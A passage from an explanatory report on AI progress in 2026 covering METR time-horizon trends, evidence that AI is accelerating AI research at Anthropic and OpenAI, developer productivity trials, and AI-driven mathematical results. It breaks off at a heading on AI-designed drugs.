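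For time horizons, that result means exponential growth that switched to a faster rate, not a doubling time that keeps shrinking. But several of the continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The cause is also uncertain because developers changed several things within a few months. Their models produced reasoning steps, used more compute to answer each question and got more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

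The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where tasks have checkable answers and so suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

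### Are people discovering things faster?

Benchmarks use problems that someone has already solved. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked instead for a change in the rate of public discoveries, treating January 2026 as the time when AI's effect might begin to show.

Software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into systems, rose most sharply. The makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, the count went from six in 2025 to 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. Microsoft's much larger count was growing at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, though only 1.3% of its 2026 vulnerabilities carried any mark of AI involvement.

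A jump between two years does not establish exponential growth, which requires growth by the same factor over several periods. The flaws also existed before anyone found them, so a burst of searching may use up the easier ones. The danger did not grow as fast as the count either. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to have used rose 10%. The second figure may catch up, since attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

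METR saw a probable acceleration in mathematics but found it hard to measure. Researchers submitted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also checked several published lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, which it called weak evidence.

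Later results have made that part of the study out of date. METR recorded six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, but AI has since solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Both are also on the list of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale published in 1998, on which METR had counted one AI-assisted solution. A third problem on that list is to find an especially efficient method of linear programming, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of limits. OpenAI released one in November, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The acceleration in mathematics is no longer in much doubt, but these lists are too short to show what kind of curve it follows.

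METR found no clear change in how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. It followed seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, the speed of a commercial planning program and the time needed to train a small language model. Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. OpenAI's recent algorithms weaken any general claim that AI doesn't help make algorithms more efficient. But linear programming was not among the seven records, and a method that is faster in theory may not make a working program faster.

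METR was puzzled by the difference between fields and suggested that people may simply have spent more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities. AI companies may also keep improvements to their algorithms secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

### Does the trend hold outside software?

The most serious objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR agrees, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks it.

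METR can reply that its follow-up research found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

AI progress on work that depends on judgement is harder to fit to any trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on them. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical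 arguments.

METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Ratings like these can show improvement, but not whether it is exponential. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's own records of the tasks models complete inside each company. At 80% success, the ECI estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

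A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every 105 days, models would reach any given horizon on OpenAI's real work about a year and a half later than on the benchmark. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay would be nearly three years. Both trends would still be exponential. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index, not measured. Even so, his comparison is a strong reason not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will do someone's job.

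### Is 50% good enough?

The 80% horizon is a better guide to everyday usefulness than the 50% horizon, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks. It is also much shorter. Todd puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14 hours, slightly above METR's later estimate of 12, but its 80% horizon at only one hour.

METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. It has not measured a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result.

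Repeated attempts can make up for some failures when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Three attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time if they were independent, but a model's attempts are not. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. Extra attempts don't help at all when nobody can easily check the answer, as with legal advice for someone who has no lawyer.

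### What happens when a benchmark fills up?

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Their scores then stop rising even if the models keep improving. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

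Saturation makes progress look slower than it is, so it is not evidence against exponential growth, though it also leaves researchers with less evidence for it. Replacing the tasks can change the slope, as it did in January. Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because somebody has to spend a month on a month-long task to time it properly.

Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful at such lengths. A project that takes months can usually be divided among several people, while a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split because each step depends on the one before. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If agents that can work for 80 hours can also plan and hand out the pieces of a larger project, they might manage projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project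 cleanly could take two months.

Todd reports a similar argument for faster-than-exponential growth. A model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a two-week feature is not ready to direct a project with a million lines of code.

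### Can the trend continue?

Developers have achieved much of this growth by increasing inputs, which can't keep multiplying forever. Spending that rose tenfold a year from $1 billion would reach $1 trillion after three years. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. The price of renting AI chips historically fell by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months around the start of 2026.

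AI can still be cheaper than human labor when its price rises. Todd estimates that a one-hour coding task costs $30 when a person does it and $0.30 when Claude does. Chip prices may even have risen because models had become more useful, although a temporary shortage would also have raised prices. High demand can fund several more years of growth, but power, chips and money would still limit it.

One unusually good model can also make a trend look faster than it is. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress after only two months. Todd thought this was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. He suggested watching whether Mythos reached a time horizon of six hours at 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for the early version, which was about three times the figure for Opus 4.6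 but only about half the level Todd was watching for.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points towards a faster rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is roughly twice the earlier pace of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's assessment relies on data that Anthropic largely redacted.

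Doubling times can change, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. For a few months, that is usually safer than predicting a sudden stop. Over longer periods, uncertainty about the growth rate dominates the forecast. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, a year of growth gives about 52 hours if the doubling time is seven months and about 178 hours if it is 105 days.

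## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI capabilities could improve faster if AI speeds up AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that progress at one company, Anthropic, had sped up and that AI was part of the reason. There is much less evidence on whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

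### The argument for a runaway speed-up

The argument has five premises:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. AI research as a whole therefore goes faster.
3. Faster research produces better AI, which does still more of the research.
4. AI's growing contribution outruns the bottlenecks, so each improvement comes sooner than the last.
5. AI that surpasses people at AI research will soon surpass them at all other cognitive work.

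Even if AI makes research faster, progress may not keep accelerating. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing an idea takes compute, which depends on physical chips.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research done per month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. The amount of research done per month keeps growing in both cases, but the doublings come faster and faster only in the first.

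### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

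METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would suggest that 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

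The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, could explain the scores of the released models alone, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. Those scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This estimate is rough because METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

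METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". The gains so far have therefore come mainly from people working with AI.

The acceleration was larger than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

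Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. This is debatable on METR's central estimates, which suggest that the total pace has roughly doubled but that AI's own contribution is less than a doubling.

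In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version of the report, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

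### What readers can't check

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how Anthropic trains its models would help competitors.

The published assessment identifies the kinds of evidence that Anthropic removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the benchmark result, but they can't check why METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration or how close Anthropic is to running short of compute or good ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration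 over the next year. Outsiders can't verify that finding, which bears directly on whether progress could accelerate out of control.

Mowshowitz believes the redacted evidence makes METR's case stronger than the published version. METR is more cautious, writing that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

METR's independence also matters more when readers have to rely on its judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that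 it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's study of its own researchers, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

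These are real tasks, so the figures are a better guide to everyday research than benchmark scores. But researchers choose what to give an agent, and they may learn to hand over the tasks it does well. The success rate would then rise even if the agents didn't improve. Researchers may instead hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, which would hide some of the improvement. A failed attempt also takes up a researcher's time if they have to find the mistake.

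Researchers are using agents more. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day to run them, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). In November, OpenAI reported a median of $2,400 a day at list prices, though the two medians may not count costs in the same way. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but more experiments speed up research only if they are useful.

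### How much of the speed-up came from extra compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute researchers use to test ideas. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer. Later that month, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that compute for experiments had probably been about as important as AI's help.

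The argument uses a simple model of Greenblatt's, in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour, L, and experimental compute, C:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI doubles the work that a company's researchers can do and compute stays the same, software progress (better algorithms and training methods) becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its experimental compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for a company with much more productive researchers not to give them more compute.

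Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if labour and compute grow by the same factor, AI's help accounts for 55% of their joint effect, going by the exponents. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 44% (55% of METR's 80%).

This is inferred from what Anthropic had reason to do rather than measured. The company's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, but that total covers training and serving customers as well as experiments. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't serve paying users. Anthropic may have wanted to expand experiments in step with its researchers' productivity but been unable to.

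Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much compute it uses for experiments. METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does, however, propose that companies publish how they allocate compute. These figures would make it possible to test Tadepalli's argument if they separated experiments from training.

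Deciding what counts as AI's contribution is also difficult. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration that came from that compute. But the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for a runaway process, because a company can run more copies of a model only if it has the chips. If progress depends on ever larger purchases of compute, money and factories will limit its speed.

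Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field with Gemini 4. He and many others had thought that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. DeepMind's recovery is evidence that neither company's lead has started to build on itself so quickly that competitors can't catch up. It is weaker evidence against a general speed-up, since all three companies could have become faster at the same time.

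### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Capabilities improve through both training compute and better software, and the growth of training compute has not sped up. To double the overall pace, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast if software accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress, or three times as fast if it accounted for half.

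Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally. If compute stays on its old trend, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast, because the required speedup is the square of the increase in progress. Working faster also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra tentatively estimates that the required speedup today is about ten times.

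This is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported speedup had reached 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, although METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A tenfold increase in speed is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because ten people have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a practical test for a smaller speedup. If AI makes staff four times as fast, the company should be just as happy without AI if its employees could get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely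 that Anthropic's models had sped up its staff this much.

Tadepalli applies a similar test to a sevenfold speed-up, the figure in the earlier explainer. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Anthropic would have to give up 91% of its experiment compute to slow progress by the same factor, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic should likewise prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects that few of those researchers would agree.

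OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Both answers imply that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast as they would with GPT-5.2. In the model, this speedup would raise the overall pace of progress by just 10% to 12%.

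The researchers compared the newer models with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and was already useful, so they were estimating the benefit of about a year's improvement, not of AI as a whole. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as working with no AI, for example, the newer models would make them about twice as fast. For the newer models to make them seven times as fast, GPT-5.2 would have had to make them more than five times as fast, which is hard to believe. The answers also come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's researchers may get more out of their models.

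If Anthropic did expand its experiments, its researchers would not need to be nearly as fast. In Greenblatt's model, if software was responsible for two-thirds of earlier progress, labour alone would have to rise about 3.8-fold to produce the 1.72-fold speed-up attributed to AI in METR's estimate. If labour and experimental compute rose by the same factor, about 2.1-fold would be enough. Both figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the true requirements would be higher. Even so, METR's benchmark result could be right while the 12-fold figure from the polls is far too high.

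Cotra and the AI Futures Project published their analyses before Tadepalli raised these objections, but their work partly answers them. Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reported gains may be too optimistic. One of their methods extends the recent pace of progress, without using the polls or assuming any further acceleration, and it still gives an early date for a superhuman AI researcher. Doubts about the polls don't affect this method, but the point about compute does, because a pace that depends on rapidly growing experiments will last only as long as the company can keep expanding them.

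### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR tested how well developers judge their own speed. It recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, so that the tasks done with AI would not simply be the easier ones.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

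The trial was small, and its participants knew the code so well that they could often work quickly without help. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, even straight after doing the work.

This evidence alone is not enough to dismiss the 12-fold figure. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would reduce 12 only to eight. But the polls may also overstate the gain because people remember the tasks on which AI helped most, or count work they would never have done without it. Tadepalli wrote the explainer in eight hours and guesses that it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold gain that did not extend to the rest of the job. He also suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they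 were "1,100% more productive", although the two mean the same thing.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey of the company's staff. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

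### How the result has changed

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025. This time, developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% or so less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The estimates were probably too low, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial likely missed some of the work on which AI helped most. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and it set out to redesign the experiment.

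This was a real change from the first trial, but much smaller than people reported about themselves. In a survey published in May 2026, the median answers were that AI made respondents three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Speed and value can differ because people use AI for minor jobs they would otherwise skip.

The respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when developers in the first trial were slower with AI. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these gains, including that its own staff gave lower estimates than others. The upward trend may be more reliable than the figures if people exaggerate by a similar amount for each year.

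| Evidence | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 0.84 times as fast |
| METR's follow-up, from August 2025 | 1.04 times as fast for new recruits, 1.22 for returning developers |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 3 times as fast, but work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable |
| Estimate from Anthropic's code output, July 2026 | More than 2 times the research output |
| OpenAI's question about what researchers would give up, November 2026 | About 1.3 times as fast as with GPT-5.2 |
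| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times as fast |

The rows cover different people, tasks and models, so they don't form a single trend. Only the first two come from randomised trials, and both tested models that are now far out of date. The estimate from code output is the opinion of one researcher, Thomas Kwa of METR, and some colleagues disagree. No randomised trial has tested whether AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as fast or 12 times as fast. Running one would be difficult because half of the work would have to be done without the tools that everyone now uses.

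### From AI research to all expert work

Even if AI took over all AI research, it would not necessarily surpass experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only how far AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate that research. They doubt that it can collect the data it needs in other fields, a question METR did not assess.

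AI research also consists largely of tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code and running experiments with numerical results, whereas a manager who reorganises a hospital may never know whether it helped. METR's benchmark result covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how it relates to wider abilities.

The AI Futures Project forecasts only a short gap between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks. Getting models to learn other jobs from far fewer examples is an AI research problem, so superhuman researchers might solve it, which would make scarce data much less of an obstacle. But if some skills can be learned only through long practice in each field, AI research could become fully automated years before most other expert work.

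## Can AI solve any problem it is applied to?

Even if AI matched the best experts in every field, a lack of expertise might not be what keeps most of the world's problems unsolved. In 2026, AI settled mathematical questions that people had been unable to answer for decades. But the United States has not yet approved an AI-designed drug, and AI tutors have raised students' results in some classrooms and lowered them in others.

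### What the optimists claim

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed version of the claim. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That progress would include the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

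He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make them, and often could have made them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of ingenuity caused the delay, more ingenuity should lead to such discoveries sooner. The argument relies on hindsight, though. Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s and led nowhere, and someone would have had to test those too.

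Amodei also sees limits to what AI can do. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress in biology into one year. He is more confident that AI can invent things than that it can end poverty, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman promised "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate" and "the discovery of all of physics". He also warned, as PC Gamer noted, that it "will not be an entirely positive story". In a blog post the following June, Altman (2025) wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. Good governance is a large condition, since it involves war, corruption and the distribution of wealth. That September, he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing, roughly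 the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might be enough to cure cancer or to give every student on earth a personal tutor. He qualified the cancer claim with "maybe", but he treated computing power as the scarce resource.

In a 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). In February 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying that computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient".

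AI cannot solve every problem, and none of the three says it can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Amodei gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people do now. The claim worth testing is that AI will soon be able to solve most of the problems people care about.

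### Solutionism

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked this kind of optimism as "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He meant the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems that the right algorithm can solve. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin with a camera in its lid that photographed what a household threw away. Paid strangers checked the photos for recyclable items, and the results appeared on Facebook. BinCam might improve a household's habits, but it doesn't change how much packaging shops sell.

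Morozov also argued that some supposed problems are not problems. The slow pace of parliamentary debate, for example, gives people who would lose from a law time to object to it, though an engineer may see the slowness and compromise as inefficient.

"Solutionism" can be an unfair label. Smallpox spread partly because of poverty and weak governments, but a vaccine still wiped it out, though delivering it took a great deal of organised effort. To judge whether a technical fix will work, we need to know what keeps the problem going.

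### What holds a problem up?

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to ask what will be in short supply once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Four shortages cover most cases, though many problems involve several of them.

| What is missing | Example | What better AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that people can check | A proof of a conjecture | Search until an answer passes the check |
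| Data that nobody has collected | Which theory of particle physics is right | Help design the instrument, which someone must still pay for and build |
| Time for experiments to run | Whether a drug taken for years prevents Alzheimer's | Choose better experiments and run more of them at once |
| Agreement between people | Where to build a power line | Find and cost the options, which the people affected may still reject |

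AI is strongest on verifiable tasks, partly because a program can mark millions of training attempts without human review. Checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile when very few succeed. If one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof, 10,000 attempts should produce about ten, and a proof checker can pick them out. Mathematicians do this with a language called Lean, whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Someone must still confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, which is much less work than checking the proof.

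### The mathematics of 2026

The optimists' best evidence comes from mathematics, where AI's results go well beyond the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

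By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomial formulas passes a simple test, other polynomial formulas can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The result therefore probably did not come from a computer trying every possibility.

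In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented the proof, which the company formalized in Lean within a day of finding it. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if the matching can have creases, but not if it must be smooth everywhere.

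Theoretical computer science changed just as fast. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the 1970s that Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

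AI has proved results about methods and has also found better ones. In October OpenAI published ways to multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. David Harvey wrote in a note on the algorithm that most researchers had believed n log n was the best possible. The saving is so small that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

AI does not solve every problem, even when the answers can be checked. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, two more of the Millennium problems, were still open in late November. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes searches that raised a record in the study of elliptic curves from 29 to 32. The searches used AI but relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

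### Are solved problems what mathematicians want?

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding.

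A proof shows that a statement is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and what else the same idea explains. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem produced tools that mathematicians use far more often than the theorem itself. If AI produces a proof that nobody learns from, the problem is solved but mathematicians miss much of the benefit.

But understanding can come after a proof. In his article on the Jacobian counterexample, Tao tried to work out why the example works, and he could not have written it before AI found the example. An engineer who needs a fast way to plan deliveries may also be content with a method that works. The medallists' objection is strongest for questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians wanted to solve mostly for the sake of the ideas.

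### A new enzyme and a dispute

AI can check fewer of its own answers in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The comparison attracted attention because the discovery of CRISPR transformed genetics, but as of early October nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not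 trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Two groups searching the same public databases could well find the same thing independently, as scientists often do. Publishing the agents' instructions and full working would show how much direction the agents were given. Whoever deserves the credit, the 21 hours covers only searching data that other people had already collected. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and turning them into a treatment would take years more.

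### How are AI-designed drugs doing?

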